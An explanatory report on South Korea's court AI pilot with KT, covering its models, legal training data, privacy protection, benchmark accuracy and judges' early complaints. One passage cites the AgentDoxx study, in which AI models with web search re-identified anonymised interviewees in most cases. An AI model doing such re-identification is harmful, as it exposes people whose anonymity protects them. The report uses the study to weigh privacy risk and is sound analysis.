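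Much less is known about the Llama K models. KT gave neither their sizes nor their origin in the March announcement. The guess that KT built them on Meta's Llama has indirect support in how the company describes Mi:dm 2.0. On the web page for its *Technical Report*, KT identifies Mi:dm 2.0 as the one among its "K Models" that it developed with its own technology. KT also told reporters that it had designed and trained Mi:dm 2.0 without outside help, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Its Own 'Mi:um 2.0' Model... Targets Government's Independent AI Project*.

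### Training a model on Korean law

*LEGALMIDM*, a paper from Korea University and KT, gives the most detailed public account of how to turn Mi:dm 2.0 into a legal model. The team trained the Base version in two stages.

In the first stage, continual pre-training, the model continues its original training task of predicting the next token, now on about 770 million tokens of legal text. Precedents and statutes made up 534 million of these, and legal questions and answers from the Korean web portal Naver made up another 169 million. The rest came from parallel English-Korean legal texts, textbooks for legal exams and a legal newspaper.

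The team mixed in 1.57 billion tokens of ordinary Korean web text, about twice as much as the legal text. A model that trains only on new material can lose abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The mixture also improved results on most of the legal tasks.

The second stage, instruction tuning, uses examples to teach the model particular tasks. Law graduates, legal professionals and two attorneys helped write about 16,000 examples covering summaries, questions about documents, open questions, multiple-choice questions, complaints and petitions. The team also had GPT-4o write questions and answers from the text of statutes, and used the exact-words check to discard any pair whose quoted provision was not in the source.

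The team then compared three ways of using those provisions in training: showing the model only the question and answer, teaching it to write the provision as part of its answer, or giving it the provision along with the question. Writing out the provision helped slightly with some document tasks but made multiple-choice accuracy clearly worse. The team chose to give the model the provision with the question. This also best matches RAG, in which the model gets the law from the search and has to apply it, so the training gives it practice in doing that and leaves it less to recite from memory.

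It is unclear how closely LegalMidm is related to the court's system. On the page *KT-Korea University Collaborative Research*, Jang writes that the work "directly contributed" to KT winning the Supreme Court contract. Financial News reported in July 2025 that the winning proposal included a legal model built on Mi:dm 2.0, and LegalMidm fits that description. But the team chose LegalMidm's tasks by looking at 20 commercial legal services, including LBox. Parties and their lawyers write complaints and petitions, and judges need help reading them.

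The timing also suggests that the courts do not use LegalMidm itself. In October 2026, eight months after the pilot opened, 안 reported that KT was still developing a specialised legal model for release by the end of the year. KT was using the model in business proposals and small-scale tests, and it had no final name. LegalMidm was most likely a prototype that helped KT win the contract and guided its later work. The courts could still be running an early version of the new model, since their pilot may be one of those tests.

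### Training data and searchable documents

Like other accounts, Choi's report leaves unclear which documents trained a model and which ones the system searches. Lee described the pilot as "loaded with" precedents, judgments and manuals, which suggests a store of documents to search. The NCA's project plan covers the processing of 7.2 million litigation records so that AI can both search them and learn from them, according to 최.

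KT's March announcement separates them more clearly. It mentions a database for searching, which KT is building from 8.38 million source documents, and separately says that KT pre-trained its own models on "20 billion pieces" of legal data.

The "pieces" are probably tokens, the usual measure of training text, although KT has not confirmed this. Twenty billion documents would be about 2,400 times the number in the database, far more than the Korean legal system could have produced. Twenty billion tokens is plausible, and would be about 26 times as much legal text as LegalMidm had. If so, KT has done a much larger training run than the published one, which is another reason to think that the court's model and LegalMidm are different.

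The NCA can delete a judgment from the database, and the next search will not return it. But if a model was trained on the judgment, traces may remain in its parameters, and the surest way to remove them is to retrain the model without it.

### Whose models the courts use

The courts say they use no commercial language models, which is consistent with KT's list only if "commercial" means an outside service that receives judges' questions. Anyone can download Mi:dm 2.0 and use it for free, including for business, under the MIT licence, so the courts can run it on their own servers without sending anything to KT.

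KT's announcement said that the company "will deploy" the three models, so the pilot that opened in February may have run on something else. There is a little evidence that Korean models are already in use. In June 2026, 김 (2026) reported in *금융부터 농업·사법행정까지…'K-AI' 모델 현장 적용 속도* that the science ministry listed KT among six developers whose models were moving into practical use, and that judicial administration was one of the fields.

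The courts' claim to independence is weaker when applied to how the models were made. Llama K is probably based on a Meta model. If KT prepared its legal training data the way the LegalMidm team did, some of the examples came from GPT-4o. Neither would expose judges' questions to Meta or OpenAI, but foreign models would still have influenced the answers judges read.

### Whether the pilot generates text

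Choi and Lee disagree on whether the pilot includes generative AI. The written summaries in Choi's account are limited evidence that it does, because the Supreme Court publishes many of its precedents with an official summary of the holding, which an ordinary search engine could display.

There is stronger evidence that the system generates its answers. RAG includes a generation step by definition, and KT said in March that the service answers questions from documents. In September, ZDNet Korea described the courts' design as generating answers from verified legal information. Generative AI was also part of the plan from early on. At a judicial training conference in 2024, a court official announced plans to introduce it on the internal network in about a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's First IOJT International Conference*. The 2025 planning report called for questions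 and answers in ordinary language, much like the generative services already on the market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues... Court Develops 'Trial Support AI'*.

The pilot therefore probably does generate short answers. The comparison in Edaily between the pilot and a portal's search engine is consistent with this, because a generated answer depends on what the search finds. If the search returns irrelevant precedents, a careful model has little to summarise, and the judge mostly sees a list of those precedents.

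### Keeping the law current on a closed network

A system on a closed network does not automatically receive changes to statutes. One expert told Edaily in November 2026 that legal AI needs a network for exchanging data in real time to keep up with amended statutes and new precedents. Korea Western Power, whose chatbot also runs on a closed network, connects to Google's Gemini when it needs current information. If the courts did this with judges' questions, they would give up the main reason for building their own system.

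The government publishes statutes in an online database, which the LegalMidm team used as a source. Software or staff can copy changes from the database at set times, check them and move them into the court network. The system then has to split the new text into passages and create vectors for them. How far the collection lags behind the law depends on how often this happens, and the NCA has not published a schedule.

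When a law is amended, the system has to keep both the old and new versions, store the dates of each, and filter by them. Suppose the legislature raises the maximum sentence for an offence from five years to seven. The two versions of the article differ by a single word, so their vectors are almost identical and the similarity score can't show which one is in force. The system still needs the old version, because a judge may need the law that applied when the defendant acted. The language model could also have learned the five-year limit in training, and it may occasionally repeat it even when the passage it is given has the new figure.

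New precedents should be easier to add, since the courts write them on their own systems, but old ones are harder to handle. When the full bench of the Supreme Court replaces an earlier interpretation, the earlier judgment stays in the database and matches a judge's question as well as before. Nothing in its text shows that it is out of date. The NCA's map of legal relations could solve this if someone records each change promptly and the system checks those links before it writes an answer.

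Replacing the search program's embedding model also takes work. Vectors from two different models are not comparable, so KT would have to create new ones for every passage in the collection, using the courts' own computers because the network is closed. Until a better arrangement exists, the system could show the date of the latest statutes and judgments in the collection next to each answer, so that judges know to look up any later changes themselves.

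## Which court records does it use, and how is personal information protected?

Choi listed the pilot's sources as judgments from all levels of court, statutes, court rules, manuals and commentaries. The judgments contain by far the most personal information.

The Korea Times's claim that the pilot covers every ruling since 2013 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If only half of the roughly 1.2 million civil lawsuits a year ended in a judgment, there would be more than seven million civil judgments since 2013, about as many as all the records planned for the full project.

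The year may explain the claim. According to the Supreme Court of Korea, the public can search online for criminal judgments that became final after 1 January 2013, and for most other kinds from 2015. "Every ruling" may therefore mean the judgments the courts had already prepared for publication. If so, the AI searched judgments from which staff had already removed the names, and the pilot poses less privacy risk than the later phases.

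### The larger collection

The later phases need case files. KT counted more than 8.38 million source documents, totaling about 25 terabytes, Financial News reported. These include judgments, complaints, briefs, answers, transcripts and reference materials. According to 최, the project plan cited in parliament lists fewer records: 7,243,781 litigation records, such as judgments, complaints and briefs.

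Neither KT nor the NCA has publicly explained the difference of about 1.14 million. The most likely reason is that KT included reference materials in its count, which are not litigation records. KT may also have counted later, after the courts had handed over more files.

KT's figures work out to about 3 megabytes per document. A ten-page judgment saved as plain Korean text takes up roughly 30 kilobytes, a hundredth of that. Much of the collection must therefore be scanned pages, formatted files or sound recordings, which software has to turn into text before the AI can search them.

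The plan also covers more than 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts, probably to develop the speech-to-text function. Another planned function would extract a particular person's address and contact details from case records. The Korea Times mentioned a routine use for it, finding addresses for the delivery of court documents. A lawsuit can stall if the court cannot reach the defendant. The same function could find the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, so it matters who can run it and whether the system logs each search.

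Judges will not use the case files for some time. Financial News reported in October 2026 that the courts would develop issue analysis and the review of new cases in 2027 and 2028.

### What outsiders can get

No private company has a comparable collection, because most South Korean judgments are hard to obtain. In *사법분야 인공지능 발전을 위한 판결문 데이터 개선방안*, a study of judgment data for AI, 박, 이 and colleagues (2021) tested the main sources by searching for lower-court criminal judgments that mention Article 250 of the Criminal Act, the murder provision.

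| Source in 2021 | Judgments found | Format | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts' free legal database | 123 | Text | Free |
| Courts' online viewing service | 6,054 | Images of pages | 1,000 won per judgment |
| LawnB (private) | 1,220 | Text | 99,000 won per month |
| CaseNote (private) | 632 | Text | 42,900 won per month |

The viewing service had by far the most judgments, but about 2 million criminal judgments were images that software could not read directly. The courts had switched to searchable files in July 2021 without converting the older ones. Buying the images at 1,000 won each would have cost a company around 2 billion won, about a seventh of the value of the KT contract, and the company would then have had to convert them to text.

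박 and colleagues also cite a 2020 parliamentary bill, according to which the free database held 3.2% of Supreme Court judgments and 0.003% of lower-court judgments. The second figure must be wrong. The database now has about 60,000 lower-court decisions, and if those were 0.003% of the total, the courts would have issued two billion. Someone probably wrote the fraction 0.003 as a percentage. The correct share would then be 0.3%, and the total about 20 million, which is plausible.

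Companies have built businesses on this scarcity. LBox, now one of the platform's contractors, collects lower-court judgments, anonymises them and sells access to law firms, according to Bizhankook's *Judgments are Money*. LBox had about 250,000 judgments in 2021 and hoped to reach a million by the end of that year. The courts have the judgments from all their cases, with the original names, as well as the complaints and briefs, which the viewing service does not offer.

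The gap could put litigants at a disadvantage. The AI might show a judge an unpublished district court ruling on similar facts, and that ruling might influence the judge's view. The losing side's lawyer may have had no way to find the ruling or to argue that its facts were different. The problem would be smaller if the pilot contained only judgments the public can also look up.

### The dispute over publishing more

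Article 109 of the Constitution makes trials and judgments public in principle, but people in the legal world disagree about how widely courts should publish judgments in practice. The Democratic Party has proposed wider publication of lower-court judgments. Bizhankook reported that the Korean Bar Association wanted lawyers to have access first, because it expected leaks of personal information even after anonymisation. Legal technology companies wanted access for everyone so they could build AI services on the data. Giving lawyers access first would also preserve their advantage over clients who might otherwise do their own research, while open access would let the companies get their data more cheaply.

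In July 2025 the Judicial AI Committee supported wider access to judgments for AI training, according to MLex's *South Korean judicial panel urges broader access to court data* (2025).

Two judges also disagreed at a conference on 27 May, which the Asia Business Daily covered in *Judicial Policy Institute Proposes Abolishing Judgment Viewing Fees and Disclosing Corporate Names*. Lee Jeonghyun, a chief judge at the Tongyeong branch of the Changwon District Court, said that people who have not paid see only about 1,000 characters of a judgment, too few to tell whether it is relevant to their case. Lee suggested abolishing the fee, offering a monthly subscription, or charging only people who view more than 100 cases a month. Lee also wanted the courts to stop masking company names, which the law does not treat as personal information.

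Kim Jaenam, a judge at the Incheon District Court, replied that the courts had masked company names since 2019 because a name can immediately reveal who runs the company. Kim also feared that free access would let people misuse judgments in bulk, and that litigants would use AI to find the court most likely to favour them. The argument about company names is strong for small firms with a single owner, but much weaker for a company like Samsung. The worry about litigants choosing courts is a less convincing reason to keep the fee, since large law firms can already pay for collections of judgments and analyse them.

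The NCA's planned AI search for the public, which Edaily reported in June 2026, would make judgments easier to find but would not make more of them public. People may still have to pay to read a judgment past the preview.

### How well the courts kept their records

Chung Tae-ho, a law professor at Kyung Hee University, told The Korea Times that the system's performance would depend on how systematically the courts had collected and organised their rulings and other records. Judges write their rulings in a word processor, as 박 and colleagues explain, so the originals are text even where the published copies are images. This gives the courts an advantage over outsiders.

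The records also need accurate links between them. A trial court may find that a defendant intended to kill, and the appeal court may reject that finding. An AI that had only the first judgment would treat the rejected finding as a fact. 박 and colleagues therefore argue that AI developers should collect first-instance and appeal judgments together.

The organising seems to have been incomplete when the project began. The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Takes First Step Toward Building "Judicial Big Data"* describes a research project that the NCA commissioned in March 2025, partly to automate statistical work that staff still did by hand and to find ways of extracting data from rulings and trial records. If the courts could not easily count the contents of their records, KT probably had a lot of sorting and labelling to do. But the research project concerned statistics, and records that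 are poorly organised for counting can still work well for search.

### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification means removing or masking details that identify people, which in a South Korean judgment include names, addresses and resident registration numbers. KT lists de-identification among the platform's services, but has not said whether it will de-identify case files before judges search them or before a model trains on them. A judge needs the real names in a pending case, but rarely those in an unrelated past case, such as an old divorce.

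The courts have removed personal information from rulings mostly by hand. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information in Court Rulings Now Removed by AI Instead of Humans* (2026) says that processing one document took about two weeks and that the public could see only 5.97% of rulings. Most of the two weeks must be waiting time, because 박 and colleagues estimate that the courts published about 234,000 criminal judgments a year, which would have taken some 9,000 full-time staff at two working weeks each. An earlier automated tool identified personal information with only about 8% accuracy.

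Choi, Kim and Chung (2026), in *K-LegalDeID*, present a much better one. The Korea University team built a set of labelled judgments from 39 areas of law and trained a small language model to find the identifiers in them. The model's F1 score was 0.9923. F1 combines precision P (the share of marked items that really are identifiers) with recall R (the share of real identifiers that the model marks):

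F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall are equal, the model misses about 0.77% of identifiers. In a judgment with 50 identifiers, the chance of catching every one is 0.9923^50, or about 68%, so roughly one such judgment in three would expose something. The real share may be lower because misses tend to cluster. For example, a model that fails on an unusual name may fail each time it appears. Even so, a person would still need to check judgments where exposure could endanger someone.

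It is not always clear which details the model should treat as personal identifiers. *Thunder-DeID*, another Korean project, describes the legal definitions of these identifiers as vague and poorly suited to software. The people who labelled the judgments for *K-LegalDeID* agreed well but not perfectly, scoring 0.7352 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

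Even with every name masked, the facts of a case can identify someone. Suppose a divorce judgment describes a dentist on a small island who has six children and lost a hand in a boating accident. Anyone on the island would know who it was. Researchers call such details quasi-identifiers, because each one fits many people but the combination may fit only one. *C-QIRF* proposes a way to rate this risk in first-instance divorce judgments after the names are removed. *Online publication of court records* (2020) lists a very large number of children, a very high income and an exceptional job among the details that courts redact, and argues that fixed rules cannot provide strong protection.

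Courts cannot simply delete such facts, because judges look for earlier cases with similar facts. If the dentist's compensation depended on the loss of a hand and the resulting loss of income, a version of the judgment that left out both would be useless for comparison.

AI has made it easier to identify people from what remains after anonymisation. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave AI models anonymised interview transcripts and let them search the web. After the researchers masked names and similar details, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of a sample. An attacker using only one model would identify fewer. Interviewees may also have more information about them online than the parties to an ordinary lawsuit. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a more reassuring test on Swiss court decisions, in which language models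 posed little risk to well-anonymised cases, although the researchers warned that this could change.

The Swiss result is closer to South Korea's situation because it concerns court decisions, but the newer study shows what models can do with web search. The risk is greatest for published judgments. The AI cannot look people up online inside the court network, but a member of staff could still recognise a neighbour's case.

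### The privacy assessment dispute

In October 2026 Kim Dong-a, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's judiciary committee, objected that the NCA had not carried out a separate privacy impact assessment for the trial-support AI. Such an assessment identifies how a system could expose personal information and how to reduce the risk. Kim supported the aim of reducing trial delays, but also criticised the project's unspent budget and promised to question the NCA about both at the annual parliamentary audit.

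Kim's office said the NCA's reason was that a 2022 assessment of the courts' next-generation electronic litigation system had found no problems. 최 reported no further reply from the NCA.

Article 33 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Prighter's *Privacy Impact Assessment* reproduces in English, requires public institutions to assess files of personal information that meet set criteria and carry a risk of a breach. The institutions must consider how much information they process, whether a third party receives it, and how likely the processing is to violate people's rights. But paragraph 10 leaves the courts' assessments to the Supreme Court's own regulations.

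Kim's office cited one of these, the court rule on protecting personal information. It said that when the courts change how they operate a system, they must assess the part that changed.

Kim has the better case, at least on the rule as the office describes it. The NCA could argue that the records are the same ones it assessed in 2022 and that they stay on the court network. That argument is reasonable for storage, but it does not cover the new uses. The 2022 assessment came about three years before the KT contract, so it is unlikely to have covered contractors preparing 7.2 million records for AI search and training, or a tool that extracts people's addresses. The NCA might also say that the platform is a new system and not a change to the old one, but a new system would seem to need its own assessment even more.

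The courts' security record is another reason for a new assessment. North Korean hackers have already stolen a large amount of court data. According to Financial News, the Supreme Court dealt with 239,145 attempted cyberattacks from January to August 2026, compared with 141,528 in all of 2025. The court completed a plan for an AI-based security system in December 2025 but has set no date for building it. 정 (2026) reported in *법원 해킹 시도 올해만 24만건…보안예산 10억원 '늑장 발주'로 날렸다* that the NCA ordered security equipment so late that a budget of 1 billion won went entirely unspent. It is hard to tell from a count of attempts how many were serious, but a database that combines millions of case files would be a valuable target.

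Kim's office also objected that the NCA had not published rules for handling the data and destroying it when the project ends. The contractors could delete their copies of complaints and transcripts, along with the search vectors made from them, but traces may remain in any model trained on those records. KT sells language models and LBox sells access to judgments, so the rules need to state whether either company may keep anything it made from the court files, including a trained model.

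## How reliable are language models at this kind of work?

Neither the NCA nor KT appears to have published an accuracy figure for the trial-support AI. When the pilot opened, the Supreme Court warned that some answers might be inaccurate, as Choi reported, but it did not say how many. A judge told Edaily in November 2026 that off-target results were fairly common.

The closest evidence comes from *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test questions on Korean judicial work that researchers at Seoul National University and KT released in May. They drew the tasks partly from the courts' ISP and partly from a survey of US federal judges. The models they tested include the general version of Mi:dm 2.0, which KT has named as the model for the court platform.

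### A test built on the courts' own plan

The test covers four tasks. Summarising judgments and picking out relevant precedents are close to what the pilot does now. Identifying the legal issues in a dispute and matching evidence to claims are closer to the planned work on case files.

In each question, the model reads a legal text, such as a judgment or an invented complaint, and answers yes or no to whether a statement about it is appropriate. One of the texts is a 2002 Supreme Court judgment that held a mortgage contract void because the person who signed it lacked the mental capacity to understand it. One statement says the court upheld the lower court's ruling and measured capacity by a fixed IQ score. The right answer is no, because the court did neither. Another statement correctly says the contract was void but leaves out why the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning.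 The right answer is again no, because a judge who read only that summary would miss the explanation that matters most for later cases.

The team wrote 1,414 such statements, about five for each question, across ten areas of law. One researcher drafted them, and a former judge checked that the instructions resembled real requests from judges. Three attorneys then separately reviewed every statement and its answer. The team dropped any statement the attorneys could not agree on, so the answer key is probably sound.

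The test may be too easy because most of its cases come from a reference collection of leading judgments for the Korean bar exam. Famous judgments are more likely than obscure district court rulings to be in a language model's training data.

### What the scores mean

The team tested 13 models: three from OpenAI, four Korean ones and six others that anyone can download. It reports the results as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the yes answers and the no answers. F1 combines precision and recall.

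Suppose the correct answer is yes for five of ten statements, and a model answers yes to all ten. Its precision on yes is 5/10 and its recall is 5/5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. It never answers no, so its F1 for no is 0. The macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.33, even though half the answers were right. Random guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

One of the Korean models, A.X-3.1-Light, answered yes to every statement and had an overall score of 0.342. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered yes 97% of the time and scored 0.386. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for eight risks.

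| Risk | What the statements test | GPT-5.4 | Mi:dm 2.0 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Invented cases, provisions or facts | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.378 |
| Omission | Missing facts, precedents or provisions that the law makes necessary | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.355 |
| Statutory misapplication | Provisions that do not fit the case | 0.822 | 0.637 | 0.343 |
| Demographic bias | The same case with a party's gender, nationality or social status changed | 0.845 | 0.670 | 0.432 |
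| Overcompliance | Questions that push towards a wrong answer | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.483 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The same question in different words | 0.923 | 0.782 | 0.350 |
| Nondeterminism | The same question five times | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.339 |
| Adjudicative overreach | Statements that decide the case instead of describing it | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.412 |
| Overall | | 0.835 | 0.728 | 0.386 |

Mi:dm came fourth overall, well ahead of the other Korean models. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version took the first two places, and Qwen3.5-9B came third with 0.771. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is downloadable and has fewer parameters than Mi:dm, so the NCA could in principle run it on its own servers. The need for a closed network therefore does not by itself explain using a weaker model, though a court may have other reasons to avoid a Chinese one.

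The Llama result shows very little about the two Llama K models that KT named for the courts, because KT has not disclosed their size or origin.

### From invented cases to missing ones

Earlier research on legal AI concentrated on hallucination. *TriBench-Ko* cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, which found that language models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about US federal cases. The rate depended partly on how prominent the case was. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools that use RAG still hallucinated. Both studies tested older models.

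The newer Korean results suggest that the best models have become fairly good at recognising false content. GPT-5.4 scored 0.933 on hallucination. This score is not directly comparable with the older rates, because rejecting an invented precedent in someone else's summary is a different skill from never inventing one. GPT-5.4 is no longer the strongest model available.

Omission is much harder. The 13 models averaged 0.450, and Mi:dm scored highest at 0.614. Mi:dm judged 112 of the 180 omission statements correctly and GPT-5.4 judged 104, while guessing would get about 90. With so few statements, a lead of eight could easily be luck. Mi:dm also answered "no" slightly more often than "yes", which helps on statements where something is missing, but it stays ahead after a correction for this.

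Precedent retrieval was the hardest of the four tasks, with an average score of 0.534. The omission part of that task had the lowest score in the whole test, at 0.293. In that part, the models saw a set of candidate cases and had to judge whether a selection from it was appropriate. On average they got a third of the 50 statements right. Random guessing would have got about half right, and always giving the more common answer would have got 76%.

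The 13 models together may have scored below chance because they interpreted the question differently from the people who wrote it. The instructions asked whether a statement was "appropriate", and a model could label a list of three relevant cases appropriate without checking whether a fourth was missing. Asking directly whether any case was missing might produce better scores, and the courts could build such a question into their system. But whatever caused the low scores, the current system would not warn a judge about the missing case.

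### Why a missing precedent is hard to notice

Suppose a tenant registered his address, moved the registration elsewhere for two months, and then moved it back. A bank took a mortgage on the building during those two months. Five precedents control whether the tenant is protected against that mortgage. Three establish that registration protects a tenant against later mortgages. Under the fourth, the protection ends when the tenant moves his registration away, and under the fifth, it starts again only from the day he moves it back.

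The system returns the first three of the five relevant sources and tells the judge that the tenant is protected, when in fact the tenant should lose. The judge opens all three and finds that each one exists and is summarized accurately. Precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/5. The judge can measure precision in a few minutes by reading the sources, but can't measure recall without already knowing that there are five.

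Finding every controlling precedent is hard even for a good system. If a case has five and the system finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it finds all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5). To find all five 95% of the time, it would need to find each one about 99% of the time.

The court process gives some protection, because the bank's lawyer has every reason to look for the fourth and fifth precedents and cite them. That protection is weaker when a party has no lawyer or when outsiders cannot easily obtain the missing ruling.

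### Leading questions and bias

Judges sometimes ask a question after they have already formed a view. To test how this affects the models, the team put leading sentences before some questions, such as one suggesting that the lower court's judgment was more persuasive. According to the paper's text, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Mi:dm resisted this best, but Mi:dm ranks sixth in the main results table.

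This is probably because the text uses a different measure, strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model is right under both versions of the question. Mi:dm ranks third on that measure. But a model can also fail it by being wrong both times, which has nothing to do with user pressure.

The paper's other figures allow an estimate of how often the answers really changed. When questions were reworded or leading, Mi:dm answered 71.6% of individual questions correctly and got both versions right 71.1% of the time. The share of pairs in which it got one version right and the other wrong is twice the difference, or about 1%. The same calculation gives about 6% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for GPT-4o. Mi:dm therefore seems very unlikely to change its answer in response to the wording of a question, at least in one-word answers. It makes more mistakes than GPT-5.4, but its mistakes are more consistent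 across versions.

The demographic bias scores need the same correction. When the team changed a party's gender, nationality or social status, Mi:dm's answer changed in about 7% of pairs. In about 28%, it was wrong both before and after the change, so most of the points it lost on this risk came from ordinary errors. Still, 7% is too high for a court, since the altered details had no legal relevance.

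### What the test leaves out

The team did not test the courts' version of Mi:dm. KT told Financial News that it had trained its models for the courts on a large amount of legal data, and this kind of training helps. When Jang and colleagues trained Mi:dm on Korean law, its average mark on legal tasks, graded by GPT-4o, rose from 6.99 to 7.65. The trained model answered 65% of multiple-choice legal questions correctly, compared with 45% for the best of four much larger general models.

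In the same study, the trained model's answers scored an average of 8.94 when it was given the relevant judgment, but only 6.10 on open questions. Neither figure measures omission separately, so it is unclear whether legal training would fix omission, the weakest point.

*TriBench-Ko* also supplied the candidate cases, so it did not test the search for them. If a search finds 80% of the controlling precedents and the model keeps 80% of those, the judge sees only 64% of the controlling precedents. The models answered only yes or no, with a limit of 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. The courts' system writes summaries, which could contain mistakes that a yes-or-no test can't detect.

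The samples for each combination of task and risk are small. The 0.293 figure comes from ten source questions with five statements each. KT's involvement is a conflict of interest because the company owns Mi:dm, one of the models tested, although a test designed to favor Mi:dm would probably not have ranked it fourth. The team has released the questions and code, so other researchers can repeat the test.

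### When the system has to search

Lee and colleagues tested the search as well. Their 226 questions on Korean statutes came with a collection of 233,544 provisions in which to find them. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Found exactly the right provisions | Quality of answer (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Not applicable | 55.0 |
| One search | 7.1% | 36.5 |
| PARSER | 27.0% | 67.3 |

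A language model graded the answers by comparing them with the correct provisions and an expert-checked answer. Its grades correlated closely with those of human graders (0.85).

The single search made GPT-4o's answers much worse than no search at all. It returned mostly irrelevant provisions, and the model either used them or stopped drawing on what it had learned in training. The same happened with the Korean model EXAONE, while the third model, Qwen, improved slightly. The courts' system could have the same problem, because RAG makes answers more reliable only if the search finds relevant provisions.

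PARSER, which searches with provisions the model has drafted, did far better, but it found exactly the right set for only about 27% of questions. The measure counts an unnecessary extra provision as a failure, so a larger share of the results may have contained everything a judge needed. GPT-4o is also old by now, and a newer model would probably draft better provisions and choose better among the results.

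Searching by meaning may help less than KT's emphasis on its vector database suggests. When Lee and colleagues tested PARSER with EXAONE as the language model, it found the exact set for 17.7% of questions with its ordinary keyword search and 16.8% with a search by meaning. Removing the later reranking and selection steps hurt results much more than changing the search method. When results are poor, the courts should therefore check every step, not only the database.

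### When the law has changed or a provision is missing

After a successful search, the model must still determine whether the provisions it found are sufficient and whether they applied at the relevant time. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested both skills with four-option multiple-choice questions on Korean law, on which guessing would score 25%.

For the questions on timing, the model reads a summary of a judgment and a description of a change in the law, such as an amendment. It then picks the combination of dates for the offence and the trial that would lead to the same result. GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting got 60% right when the new rule applied and 5% when the old rule applied. A score that far below guessing means the model was applying the new rule almost every time.

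More reasoning helped a lot. GPT-5 got 49% of the old-rule questions right on its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 72% right on a low one. Criminal judges often need the old rule, so a court should not turn the reasoning down to save money.

On questions about missing law, however, more reasoning lowered accuracy. The model received a question from a legal aid consultation along with all, some or none of the provisions needed to answer it. It then had to pick the missing provision or indicate that nothing was missing. With a low amount of reasoning, GPT-5 got 97% right when it had all the provisions it needed, 76% when it had only irrelevant ones, and 65% when it had only some of the ones it needed. With minimal reasoning, it got 72% right when it had only some of them.

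Jung and colleagues suggest that when a model has a partly complete set of provisions, it fills the gap from memory and carries on. As evidence, they found that adding unrelated Chinese legal questions and answers to the input, which should make the model rely less on memory, raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to 4.4 points. Adding random characters had almost no effect. The evidence is thin, since all 279 of these questions come from only 22 consultations. But it fits the tenant example, where a model as well as a judge could mistake three correct precedents out of five for a complete answer.

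The models were also poor at recognising when the Supreme Court had reversed its own precedent. Given a description of such a change, GPT-5 identified the cause 54% of the time and Gemini 45%, both with low reasoning. If staff record these reversals in the NCA's map of legal relations, the system doesn't have to rely on the model to spot them. This is manageable because the full bench decided only 498 cases between 1993 and 2023, according to figures that Jung and colleagues cite.

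### A fair test of the courts' own system

An expert told Edaily in November 2026 that accuracy matters most in legal AI because cases decide people's property and liberty. The NCA could measure accuracy without waiting for the later phases by using a random sample of the real questions judges already submit to the pilot, with any identifying details removed. These questions would represent the work better than exam cases do.

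The size of the sample matters. For an accuracy rate p measured on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the system gives complete answers to 80% of questions, a test with 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points, which is good enough to tell whether an update has made a real difference.

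Next the NCA would need an answer key. Two legal researchers could work on each question separately, without the AI, and list every precedent and provision a judge would need. A third could settle their disagreements. If each researcher spent two hours on a question, the first stage would take 1,600 hours, less than one person's working year. The researchers would miss some rulings too, so if the AI found a relevant one missing from their list, they should add it to the key rather than mark it as an error.

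The test should score the search and the written answer separately. If the search doesn't return the fourth tenant precedent, KT has to fix the search. If the search returns it but the summary omits it, the problem is in the language model or its instructions. For each question, the graders would record whether the answer contained every item on the list, whether each sentence's source supported it, and whether a missing item would have changed the result, for example from the tenant winning to the tenant losing.

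Some test questions should be designed to mislead the system. The NCA could temporarily remove a controlling precedent from the collection and check whether the system reports that it lacks grounds for an answer. It could ask the same question with a date before an amendment and then with a date after it. It could also add a leading sentence to a question and check whether the answer changes.

The results would be hard to interpret without a comparison. If the AI found every controlling authority for only 60% of questions, it would still be an improvement if judges using the old keyword database managed 45% in the same time. A group of judges could answer part of the sample with each tool. The NCA could also put the purely legal questions, which reveal nothing about a pending case, to a commercial service to measure how much quality is lost by using the closed network.

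KT and its partners should not see the questions beforehand, because they could adjust the system to fit them. The Judicial AI Committee could run the test, but it is not fully independent of the project, so outside lawyers should do the grading without knowing which tool produced which answer. The NCA could publish half of the questions with the scores and keep the other half secret for retesting whenever KT changes the model or the search.

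## How has the pilot gone so far?

The NCA does not appear to have published any test of the pilot or count of its users. Outsiders know about the first nine months mostly from a few comments in a newspaper and from budget figures that a member of the National Assembly released. The comments are unfavourable, and so are the budget figures at first sight, though they are not as bad as they look.

### What judges have said

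In a headline on 23 November 2026, Edaily reported that judges were turning their backs on the system and quoted a complaint that it produces a string of irrelevant precedents. A civil judge said that mainly associate judges were trying it, and that it gave wrong results often enough to be useful only for reference. One person likened it to a web portal's search engine and said it had low intelligence, especially compared with generative AI.

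Associate judges are the main users, as expected, since they usually research and draft for their panels. But most first-instance cases go to a single judge, who has no associate to do the research. If those judges have tried the system and given up on it, that is a worse sign than a presiding judge leaving it to a junior colleague.

The few anonymous comments are good evidence that some judges were still getting poor results after nine months, but they don't show how many. Even if only 5% of the country's judges disliked the system, a reporter could choose from nearly 160 critics, and judges who find it useful have little reason to tell a newspaper. On the other hand, some unhappy judges may not want to criticise their own institution's project, even anonymously.

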